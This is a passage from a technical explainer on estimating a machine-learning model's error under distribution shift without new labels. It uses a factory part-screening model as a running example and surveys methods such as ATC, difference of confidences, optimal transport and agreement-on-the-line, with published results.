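With the flag as the only input, the model's probability of a fault is 52.9% for a flagged case and 3.0% for an unflagged one. Step 2 changes nothing on the first pass, so the average probability is 30.5%, the share of faulty cases that covariate shift would imply. Later passes give 38.8%, 44.1% and 46.9%, and the estimate settles at 50%, as with the confusion matrix. The two methods can differ once the model gives each photograph its own probability, because expectation-maximisation also uses the difference between a doubtful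 flag and a confident one.

Saerens and colleagues compared expectation-maximisation with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data, with two equally common classes in training. Expectation-maximisation gave estimates closer to the true class shares at the extremes. When the true share of one class was 10%, it estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, they estimated 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods erred towards the training share of 50%. A likely reason for the confusion-matrix method's error is that the researchers measured the matrix on the training cases, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on fresh data.

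Errors of this size would matter more to an insurer than to someone interested only in the error rate. If 10% of deployment cases were faulty but the estimated share were 18.1%, the screening model's estimated error rate would be off by less than one percentage point, but the estimated number of missed faults would be nearly double the true number.

Unlike the confusion-matrix method, expectation-maximisation also needs the model's probabilities to be reasonably accurate on the source data. An operator with a badly calibrated model therefore has a reason to prefer the confusion-matrix method, even though it discards information.

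### Weighting by detected events

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, divide inputs into just two groups, ordinary and shifted. If a share *p* of inputs is shifted, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{accuracy on ordinary inputs} + p\times\text{accuracy on shifted inputs}$$

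They measure the two accuracies beforehand on labelled data and use an OOD detector during operation to estimate *p*, the share of inputs that are shifted. They correct the alarm rate for the detector's mistakes with the same algebra as the confusion-matrix method. If a detector catches 90% of shifted inputs and raises false alarms on 20% of ordinary ones, an alarm rate of 34% means *p* is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 20%.

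The researchers simulated deployment by mixing shifted images into a stream at different rates, using five image collections. Their accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. At high rates of shift, this was often far better than assuming that accuracy stayed at its validation level, but it was typically no better at low rates. The correction also assumes that the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stay constant, which Li and colleagues' findings about detectors make doubtful.

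A larger difficulty is that inputs can shift in different ways, and some reduce accuracy much more than others. The researchers trained a model to outline polyps (growths in the bowel), and it succeeded on 87% of test images like its training data. On three collections from elsewhere, it succeeded on 74%, 71% and 33%. If 30% of inputs were shifted, overall accuracy would be 83% if they resembled the easiest collection and 71% if they resembled the hardest. The operator can't tell from the detector's alarm rate which figure applies, and so needs labelled examples of the shift that is happening.

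Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also assigned illustrative costs to the outcomes, with $635 for a correct detection and $6,735 for a missed polyp. On these figures, a system without a detector cost more than having a clinician review every case when more than about 40% of inputs were shifted. But at high rates of shift, the estimated cost of that system was well below the true cost, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating for anyone pricing the losses.

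### When the data are faulty

All of these methods treat a change in the recorded inputs as a change in the population, but it may instead be a fault in the records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave. If a database fault records zero listening for people who are still active, they appear to have stopped listening, but they are no more likely to leave than before. Importance weighting then gives extra weight to customers in the old data who really had stopped listening, and who were more likely to leave than the people affected by the fault.

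The study measured errors in estimates of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases caught. When only customers' behaviour changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01. When a fault set the listening records of half the customers to zero, it was off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by 0.09. With both changes at once, importance weighting was again worse, off by 0.11 compared with 0.06.

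The study also tested *optimal transport*, which pairs each new record with an old one and carries over the old label. This in effect assumes that the records have changed but the customers have not. The method was off by 0.05 under the database fault, but by 0.41 when behaviour changed and by 0.36 when both occurred.

The proposed method handles the two changes separately. The operator first uses system logs to find out what has gone wrong with the data, then damages the old labelled records in the same way. For example, if a customer's age is newly missing in 60% of current records, the operator deletes it from 60% of the old ones and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then reweights the damaged records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault hasn't affected, and scores the model against the known labels.

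The researchers tested this on twelve public data sets from a benchmark called TableShift and on three sets that run over time. The populations in these data already differed, and the researchers added faults of their own, such as missing fields, out-of-date records and changed category codes. For missing data, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Method | TableShift | Customer departures | Loan defaults |
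|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting on all variables | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Reproducing the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reweighting on unaffected variables only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Combining the two steps also gave the lowest error in most other comparisons, but making no correction was slightly better for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data.

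A camera fault, such as a smear on the lens, is a third possible explanation for the screening model's flag rate. Suppose that 20% of parts are still faulty and the model still catches 90% of them, but the smear makes some sound parts look faulty. If the model flags 55% of parts, its false-alarm rate must have risen from 20% to 46%, and its error is then 39%. Importance weighting would still estimate the error at 27.2%. An operator who knew about the smear could estimate the error without labelling any new parts, by reproducing the smear on the old labelled photographs and running the model on them again.

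The method depends on knowing about the fault. In most of the experiments, the researchers gave it complete information about the faults they had introduced. When they introduced four at once, the estimates got worse with each fault they left unidentified. The reweighting step still assumes that customers who match on the unaffected variables are otherwise the same as before and leave at the same rate.

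In a twelve-week illustration with the streaming data, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without the added faults. The researchers could see that the method had missed it because they had the outcomes for the whole period, but in the setting they simulated, labels arrive after 37 days.

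## Reading the error from the model's confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible label and output the most probable one. The probability of that label is the model's *confidence*. Reweighting uses old labelled cases to represent new ones, but confidence comes directly from running the model on the new cases. An operator can estimate the model's error from these confidences by assuming a relationship between confidence and accuracy.

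Suppose the screening model gives these confidences on ten validation cases and ten deployment cases, sorted from highest to lowest:

| | Confidence in each answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Validation | 99, 97, 96, 94, 91, 88, 85, 79, 66, 58 |
| Deployment | 98, 95, 93, 86, 81, 74, 69, 64, 60, 55 |

Inspectors checked the validation cases and found two wrong answers, the ones at 91% and 58% confidence, so the validation error is 20%. Nobody has checked the deployment cases.

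### Average confidence

For a model that stays calibrated in deployment, the estimated error is one minus its average confidence:

$$\hat R_{\text{AC}} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\, p_j(x_i)$$

where $p_j(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives label *j* for deployment case *i*. The ten deployment confidences average 77.5%, so the estimate is 22.5%.

If a calibrated screening model's confidence depended only on whether it flagged a case, it would be 52.9% confident when it did and 97.0% confident when it didn't. At a flag rate of 55%, average confidence would give an error estimate of 27.2%, the same as reweighting under covariate shift. Under label shift, the true error would be only 15%, because the model would be underconfident in its flags, 82% of which would be right.

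For average confidence to match accuracy on new data, the accuracy at each level of confidence has to stay the same, and covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose half the photographs that a model labels with 80% confidence are bright and half are dim, and the model is right on 95% of the bright ones and 65% of the dim ones. If every photograph in deployment is dim, the model will be right on only 65% of those it labels with 80% confidence, even though no photograph's correct label has changed.

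Neural networks are also often overconfident on source data. In the example, average confidence on the validation cases is 85.3%, but accuracy is only 80%. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct for this by assuming that the model is overconfident by the same amount after the shift. Their *difference of confidences* (DoC) adds the fall in average confidence to the source error:

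$$\hat R_{\text{DoC}} = R_{P_S}(f) + \big(\bar c_S-\bar c_D\big)$$

Here $\bar c_S$ and $\bar c_D$ are the average confidences on source and deployment cases. The estimate for the ten cases is 20% + (85.3% − 77.5%), or 27.8%.

Guillory and colleagues tested this on twelve neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new data included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames of the same kinds of object. In another version, which uses more labelled data, they corrupted labelled photographs with effects such as blur, measured how much accuracy fell, and fitted a line that predicts the fall from the difference of confidences.

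| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Assume no change | 23 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 7.2 |
| Difference of confidences with fitted line | 5.0 |

The paper's reported 46% reduction comes from the fitted version. The gain from the plain version is less certain because its uncertainty range overlaps with that of average confidence. The fitted line was less useful for networks whose training included artificial corruptions.

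Another method they tested measures the distance between the model's internal features on old and new data. It did as well as the fitted version of DoC on new kinds of artificial corruption, where both were off by 3.9 points, but no better than average confidence on the natural shifts. A good result on artificially corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on a real change of population.

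### Counting the doubtful answers

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, counts doubtful answers instead of averaging confidences.

1. Measure the error on the labelled validation cases. In the example it is 20%.
2. Choose a threshold *t* that leaves the same share of validation cases below it. Two of the ten must fall below, so *t* lies between 66% and 79%. Take the midpoint, 72.5%.
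3. Count the deployment cases below *t*. There are four, at 69%, 64%, 60% and 55%.
4. Report their share as the estimated error, which is 40%.

In symbols, with *s(x)* for the model's confidence on input *x*,

$$P_S\big(s(X)<t\big)=R_{P_S}(f),\qquad \hat R_{\text{ATC}}=P_D\big(s(X)<t\big)$$

The same twenty confidences have now given error estimates of 22.5%, 27.8% and 40%. With so few validation cases, the threshold could be anywhere from just above 66%, which would give an estimate of 30%, to 79%, which would give 50%. More labelled validation cases would narrow that range.

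ATC doesn't need the confidences to be calibrated, because only their order relative to the threshold matters. It also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In the validation data, the wrong answer at 91% is above the threshold and a correct one at 66% is below it, and these two cancel out. In general,

$$\hat R_{\text{ATC}}-R_{P_D}(f)=P_D(\text{right and below }t)-P_D(\text{wrong and above }t)$$

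The two terms on the right are equal in the validation data by construction. ATC is accurate in deployment only if they stay equal there.

Garg and colleagues prove that this happens in one artificial setting, where each input has a reliable feature that always indicates the correct label and a misleading one that only tends to. ATC remains accurate if the shift changes only how often the misleading feature agrees with the label. But if the shift removes the inputs on which the reliable feature is strongest, ATC can underestimate the error. This happens when there are too few correct answers below the threshold to offset the mistakes above it.

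In 2022 they reported that ATC's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They tested it on image collections, product reviews and online comments, using standard image networks and a small language model. Most of the shifts were corruptions, newly collected data or changes of location and time. They also used a benchmark called BREEDS, in which a model learns broad categories of object from some subtypes and then meets others. Some of their results, as average errors in percentage points, were:

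| Test | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Cell microscopy | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC's advantage over average confidence was more than sevenfold on ImageNet but slight on the microscopy images. On new subtypes of animal, ATC was still the most accurate of the three methods, but it was off by 11 points. Guillory and colleagues had fitted a line to DoC using corrupted photographs. Doing the same with labelled shifts of the familiar subtypes roughly halved DoC's error on new subtypes, but DoC was still less accurate than ATC.

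### A separate correction for each class

A common way to calibrate a network is *temperature scaling*, which divides its raw scores $z_j$ by a constant *T* before converting them into probabilities:

$$c_i(T)=\max_j\frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_{il}/T}}$$

A larger *T* makes the model less confident. For error estimation, the operator can choose the *T* at which average confidence on the validation data equals accuracy. But a single *T* adjusts every class the same way. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) points out that networks trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident when they predict those classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. The paper's tool, MOVAL, therefore fits separate parameters for each class.

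Suppose the screening model were 82% confident in every answer. That matches its overall validation accuracy, so fitting a single temperature would leave its confidence unchanged, and the deployment error estimated from average confidence would be 18% whatever the flag rate. Correcting flagged and unflagged cases separately would change the confidences to 52.9% and 97.0%, and the estimated error at a flag rate of 55% would be 27.2%.

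Class-wise calibration also lets MOVAL estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases the model detects). In the screening example, the corrected confidences give the same counts of false alarms and missed faults as the covariate-shift estimate.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 settings, most of which involved simulated or real changes in how images were acquired. They report that it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks, and by more than half in *segmentation*, where a model labels every pixel of an image. Combining several measures of confidence gave the most reliable estimates.

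Class-wise calibration needs enough labelled validation cases in every class. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, applied it to ATC on a microscopy task with 1,139 classes, many with only a few validation cases. The average error of ATC's estimates rose from 6.0 to 8.9 points. A factory would have the same difficulty with rare faults.

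### Scores without a percentage

Other methods calculate a score that tends to rise or fall with accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, argue that confidence alone misses a common failure, in which a model has high confidence in its answers but gives the same few answers for almost every input. They therefore also consider how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

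The *nuclear norm* combines confidence and spread. Write the model's probabilities as a matrix *P* with one row for each of *n* cases and one column for each of *k* classes. The score is

$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions. With two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and divides the cases evenly. It is 0.71 if the model is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.5 if it gives both labels a probability of 50% every time.

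An even spread of predictions doesn't indicate accuracy when the true classes are uneven. If the screening model gave every answer with 100% confidence, its score would rise from 0.987 at a flag rate of 34% to 0.999 at 55%. The rise would look like an improvement even if a smear on the lens had caused the extra flags. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind may work poorly when the classes are severely imbalanced.

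Another score, MaNo, measures how concentrated each case's probabilities are:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}|q_{ij}|^4\Big)^{1/4}$$

The $q_{ij}$ are the model's probabilities, calculated with a gentler formula than usual if its predictions are close to uniform. Raising them to the fourth power gives large probabilities most of the weight. Deng and colleagues class MaNo as a confidence measure because a model that is certain of the same label for every input scores as well as one that is certain of different labels for different inputs.

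Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, instead measure how strongly the new data would change the model if it trained on them. If the model's confidence on a case exceeds a threshold, their method takes its answer as the label, and otherwise it picks a label at random. It then calculates the training loss $\mathcal L$ on these provisional labels and the gradient with respect to the weights ω of the network's last layer:

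$$\text{GdScore}=\lVert\nabla_{\omega}\,\mathcal L\rVert_p$$

A large gradient means that the model fits the provisional labels poorly, which the method treats as a sign of low accuracy. The researchers report that their method gave the best results among nine methods on eleven benchmarks. They also give a theorem linking gradients to error, but it applies to the gradient calculated from the true labels, while the score uses provisional ones. They assume that most mistakes occur at low confidence. If the model is confidently wrong, the method treats the wrong answer as correct and the gradient hardly changes.

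Researchers judge the nuclear norm, MaNo and GdScore by how closely they correlate with accuracy over many test sets. Pricing also requires converting a score into an error rate, and even with a nearly perfect correlation, an operator may not know whether a score of 0.9 means an error of 5% or 25%. Finding out requires labelled data from several shifts, and the relationship must then hold for the next shift too.

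### Confident mistakes on new inputs

All of these methods assume that confidence relates to correctness in deployment much as it did in the data used to develop or calibrate them. An unfamiliar input can break that relationship if it resembles something the model has learned to recognise.

Suppose a new supplier's parts have a harmless machining mark that the screening model mistakes for a crack. It flags every one of them with 97% confidence, and all of them are sound. On other parts it behaves as it did in validation, flagging 34% and erring on 18%. The overall flag rate of 55% then implies that about 318 of every 1,000 parts are marked ones. The results per 1,000 deployment cases are:

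| | Marked parts | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 318 | 682 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 318 | 123 | 441 |
| Average confidence | 97% | 82% | 86.8% |
| Below the ATC threshold | 0 | 123 | 123 |

The true error is 44.1%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 13.2%, and so does DoC, because the model was calibrated on the source data. ATC gives 12.3%. All three estimates imply that the model's error has fallen from 18% on the validation data, when it has more than doubled. If the marks were real cracks, the confidences could be identical, and the true error would be 12.3%.

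Real models make mistakes like this. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) shows a network confidently misclassifying animals of breeds and species missing from its training data, and people of unfamiliar ages. Guillory and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators chose to be hard for ImageNet classifiers. Average confidence differed from accuracy there by 48 points, and the estimate from DoC, using a line fitted to corrupted photographs, was still off by 39.

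### Using the expected mix of labels

An operator who knows roughly how many parts are faulty can sometimes tell that a confident model is wrong. If 20% of parts are faulty and the model flags 55%, at least 35% of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is.

Optimal transport, used earlier to pair new records with old ones, can build this reasoning into an error estimate. Here it pairs the model's predictions with a list of labels in the expected proportions, choosing the pairing that requires the smallest total change:

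$$\hat R_{\text{OT}}=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\big|p_j(x_i)-y_{\pi(i),j}\big|$$

Each $y$ is a label written as a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and π assigns one label to each case. With two classes, the best pairing assigns the "faulty" labels to the cases with the highest predicted probability of being faulty.

Suppose the screening model is 97% confident in every answer, so average confidence gives an error of 3%. If the model flags 55% of cases, optimal transport assigns the label "faulty" to 20% of all cases, all of them flagged. It must label the other flagged cases, 35% of the total, "sound", and it counts each of these as 0.97 of an error. It counts each case in the remaining 65%, where the label matches the model's answer, as 0.03 of an error. The estimated error is therefore 0.65 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.97, or 35.9%. This is close to the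 true error of 39% if a smeared lens caused the extra flags and 20% of parts are still faulty. If label shift caused them and half the parts are now faulty, the true error is 15%, but the estimate is still 35.9%.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how well neural networks detect targets at sea. They show that average confidence is equivalent to optimal transport with the model's own answers as the expected labels. No other set of labels gives a lower error estimate, which helps explain why average confidence is so often optimistic. But average confidence can also overestimate the error, as it does for the screening model under label shift.

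Their data came from a radar on the Chinese coast, which made 71 recordings over about three days in November 2022. The researchers trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested each detector on the other 70, which gave 560 error estimates. The sea was rougher in some recordings than in others. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating, they grouped the results by true error rate, averaged within each group and then averaged the groups. The resulting errors, in percentage points, were:

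| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC, using maximum confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The version with a threshold works like ATC but counts pairings with a high cost instead of answers with a low confidence.

These are large improvements, but the method assumes that the class proportions stay about the same as in training. That was reasonable here, since the recordings came from one site over a few days and the targets included two fixed buoys. It would be much less safe for an insurer covering a factory where the share of faulty parts may have changed. The basic method also uses the same distance as an earlier method, confidence optimal transport (COT), but the radar study didn't compare the two.

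Roschewitz and Glocker tested COT on a wider range of shifts. When models trained on photographs had to classify paintings, sketches and cartoons, COT was off by 12.6 points on average, compared with 46.0 for ATC. On new subtypes of animal, COT was off by 19.0 points and ATC by 18.0.

### Treating distant inputs as mistakes

Roschewitz and Glocker propose ignoring the model's confidence on inputs that are too far from its training data. They measure distance using the features in the network's second-to-last layer. For a deployment case with features $f_i$, they average the distance to its *K* nearest training cases, whose features are $n_i^{(k)}$:

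$$D_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert f_i-n_i^{(k)}\big\rVert_2$$

The method uses 25 neighbours and sets a distance cutoff that 99% of validation cases fall within. It counts a deployment case as correct if the case is within the cutoff and the model's confidence is above the ATC threshold, and as wrong otherwise. The refined version sets a separate cutoff for each class.

On 13 image-classification tasks, with between 18 and 259 models per task, this refined version reduced ATC's estimation error by a median of 30%. Its estimation error was also a median of 27% lower than COT's. The average errors on some of the shifts, in percentage points, were:

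| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| New subtypes of animal | 18.0 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| Tissue images from another site | 2.7 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

The distance check made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this to a validation set that lacked some of the 182 animal classes, which led to a poor cutoff. They also warn that the check can be far too pessimistic under extreme shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, because a model may classify some distant inputs correctly.

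If the screening model's features placed the new supplier's marked parts far from all its training cases, the check would count all 318 as mistakes. The estimated error would then be about 44%, close to the true figure. The estimate would be the same if the marks were real cracks, but the true error would then be only 12.3%.

But the marked parts might not look distant. The model flags them because they resemble cracked parts, so their features may lie among those of the cracked parts it trained on. Something similar happened with the dogs in Li, Lu and colleagues' test of a distance-based detector. If so for the marked parts, the check would accept them and the estimate would stay near 12%. Counting distant inputs as mistakes makes an estimate more cautious, but an insurer can't treat the result as an upper limit on the error.

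## Reading the error from disagreement between models

When the screening model is confidently wrong about the new supplier's parts, its confidence doesn't reveal the mistake. A second model trained for the same job might give a different answer. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and counting these disagreements requires no labels.

### Two runs of the same training

Two training runs on the same data produce different neural networks, because the starting weights and the order of the training cases are usually random. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks this way and found that they disagreed on unlabelled test images about as often as each was wrong. In one experiment, networks with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%. Two networks with that error rate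 could in principle disagree on anywhere from 0% to 67.4% of the images.

The explanation involves the calibration of an *ensemble*, a collection of models trained for the same task. Suppose a factory trained a very large number of screening networks, and write *q* for the share of them that call a given part faulty. The ensemble is calibrated if, among parts with a given *q*, a share *q* really are faulty. For those parts:

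- Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one answers "faulty" and the other "sound", which has probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, or 2*q*(1 − *q*).
- A randomly chosen network is wrong if the part is faulty and it answers "sound", or the reverse. The probability is again *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*.

The two rates are equal at every *q*, so the average disagreement equals the average error. If the share of faulty parts is *p* instead of *q*, the same calculation gives

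$$\text{error}-\text{disagreement}=(p-q)(1-2q)$$

For example, if 90% of the networks call each part in a group faulty but only 60% of the parts are faulty, two randomly chosen networks disagree on 18% of the parts on average, and a single network is wrong about 42% on average.

With two possible answers, two models agree whenever both are wrong, so their disagreement rate is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. For two models with the same error rate, disagreement therefore equals error only if they share exactly half their mistakes. In this table of ten parts (F for faulty, S for sound), models A and B each make two mistakes and share one of them, on part 4:

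| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | F | F | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | S |
| Model B | F | F | F | F | S | F | S | S | S | S |
| Correct answer | F | F | F | S | F | F | S | S | S | S |

They disagree on parts 5 and 6, so disagreement and error are both 20%. Now suppose that parts 1 to 4 all have the harmless machining mark that looks like a crack:

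| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | F | F | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | S |
| Model B | F | F | F | F | S | F | S | S | S | S |
| Correct answer | S | S | S | S | F | F | S | S | S | S |

The models' answers haven't changed, so they still disagree on 20% of parts, but each is now wrong on 50%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested disagreement on shifted data, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches from the same seven categories. For networks already trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except on shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. An operator can't tell in advance whether disagreement will match error on a new shift. Checking the ensemble's calibration requires deployment labels, which, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, would defeat the purpose.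 Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an operator would most want the estimate.

### From accuracy lines to agreement lines

Disagreement may still help estimate the error when the two aren't equal, if they change together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of many models on old and new data. On many shifts, including new versions of standard photograph collections and satellite images, the models' accuracy on the new data, plotted against their accuracy on the old, fell close to a straight line, regardless of network design or training time. The pattern was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue. The line can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old,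 but fitting it requires labels for the new data.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to estimate the line without labels for the unfamiliar data. When neural networks' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of them agree also tend to fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

1. Collect several networks trained for the task.
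2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the validation inputs and on the deployment inputs.
3. Convert the rates with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relationship straighter.
4. Fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b*, and check how closely the points follow it.
5. Apply the same line to the tested model's validation accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b$$

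Suppose the factory has the screening model, A, and two other networks, B and C, with these agreement rates:

| Pair | Validation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 80% |
| A and C | 85% | 74% |
| B and C | 80% | 68% |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.24. Model A's validation accuracy of 82% then corresponds to a deployment accuracy of about 70%, or an error of 30%.

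A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the tested model's own agreement rates in deployment. Writing *z* for a converted rate, each pair of models *h* and *h′* gives an equation for the average of their two unknown accuracies:

$$\frac{z_D(h)+z_D(h')}{2}=z_D(h,h')+a\left(\frac{z_S(h)+z_S(h')}{2}-z_S(h,h')\right)$$

Terms with one model are accuracies, terms with two are agreement rates, and *S* and *D* stand for source and deployment. Three or more models give enough equations to solve for every model's accuracy.

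Baek and colleagues tested this on hundreds of networks. Some of the average errors in estimated accuracy appear below, in percentage points. R² measures how well the line fits the agreement rates, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² | ALine-D | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| New small photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
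| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The quality of the fit is a useful warning on the last two shifts, where the estimates are worse, but a close fit doesn't guarantee that the agreement and accuracy lines match. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement rates followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the accuracy line.

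If the models share their mistakes, the line can fit well even when the true error is much larger than the estimate. In the earlier case, 318 of every 1,000 parts have the harmless mark and model A is wrong about all of them. If B and C make the same mistake, every pair agrees on all the marked parts, and agrees on the other parts as often as in validation. The deployment agreement rates are then 93.2%, 89.8% and 86.4%. These points also lie almost exactly on a line, which gives model A an estimated error of 12.3%, although its true error is 44.1%.

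The method also needs several models. An operator with only one can compare copies of it saved during training. On one set of new photographs, the estimate from saved copies was off by 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 for independently trained networks. An operator whose model isn't a neural network may have no usable line. On photographs with artificial fog, the accuracies of random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreement rates fell on different lines.

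### Fine-tuned models need the right kind of variety

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large model already trained on broad data, and *fine-tune* it, meaning they train it a little further for their own task. Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model share most of their training, so they may make the same mistakes on new data.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: giving each a different random final layer, showing each the training cases in a different order, and training each on a different tenth of the data. Only the random final layers reliably produced agreement lines that matched the accuracy lines. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on new data as on old data, even though their accuracy fell.

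The effect on the estimates was large. The errors below are percentages of the true performance, not percentage points:

| Shift | Random final layers | Different order | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Sentence pairs from a new source | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

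Combining different foundation models (versions of GPT, OPT and Llama) also worked for language tasks. It is riskier for images, because vision models that were trained on different datasets can have different accuracy lines.

The paper's main comparison with other methods leaves out shifts where the agreement line fitted poorly, including the wildlife cameras and the tissue images. That is reasonable because the method has a built-in check for poor fit, but its average error in that comparison covers only the shifts that pass the check. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning.

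### When better models do worse

If the accuracy line slopes downwards, the models that look best in validation are the worst in deployment. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this by combining *label noise* (wrong labels in the training data) with *nuisance features* (properties of the input unrelated to the correct answer).

A network large enough to fit every training label will also fit the wrong ones. The features that determine the correct answer can't explain a wrong label, so the network memorises it using nuisance features. This may do little harm on data like the training set, but if the nuisance features change in deployment, all the memorised associations start to affect the answers.

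The researchers tested this on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly associated with the label. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained over 400 networks. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those more accurate on the old data tended to be less accurate on the new data. Without label noise, the relationship was positive. With noise, it was still positive but weaker among networks that hadn't fitted every noisy label, for instance because training had stopped early.

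They also proved a result for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses *k* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size, and the shift tends to push those features against it, with strength γ. For an input that the classifier puts in the positive class before the shift, the chance that the shift reverses the answer is at least

$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

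where *C* is the largest score the classifier gives any input and σ measures how much the shift varies. The result requires *C* to be no more than *k*τγ, so that no input is too far from the boundary for the shift to move it across. Relying on more nuisance features makes a reversal more likely. In simulations with label noise, larger training sets led the classifier to use more of them. Its accuracy rose on the old data and fell on the new.

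The label noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, and few factories would mislabel parts nearly that often. But the simulations used a default noise rate of 20%, and inspectors do make mistakes. An operator who suspects noisy labels has a reason to avoid networks that fit the training data perfectly. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether agreement rates would also depart from their linear trend and warn the operator.

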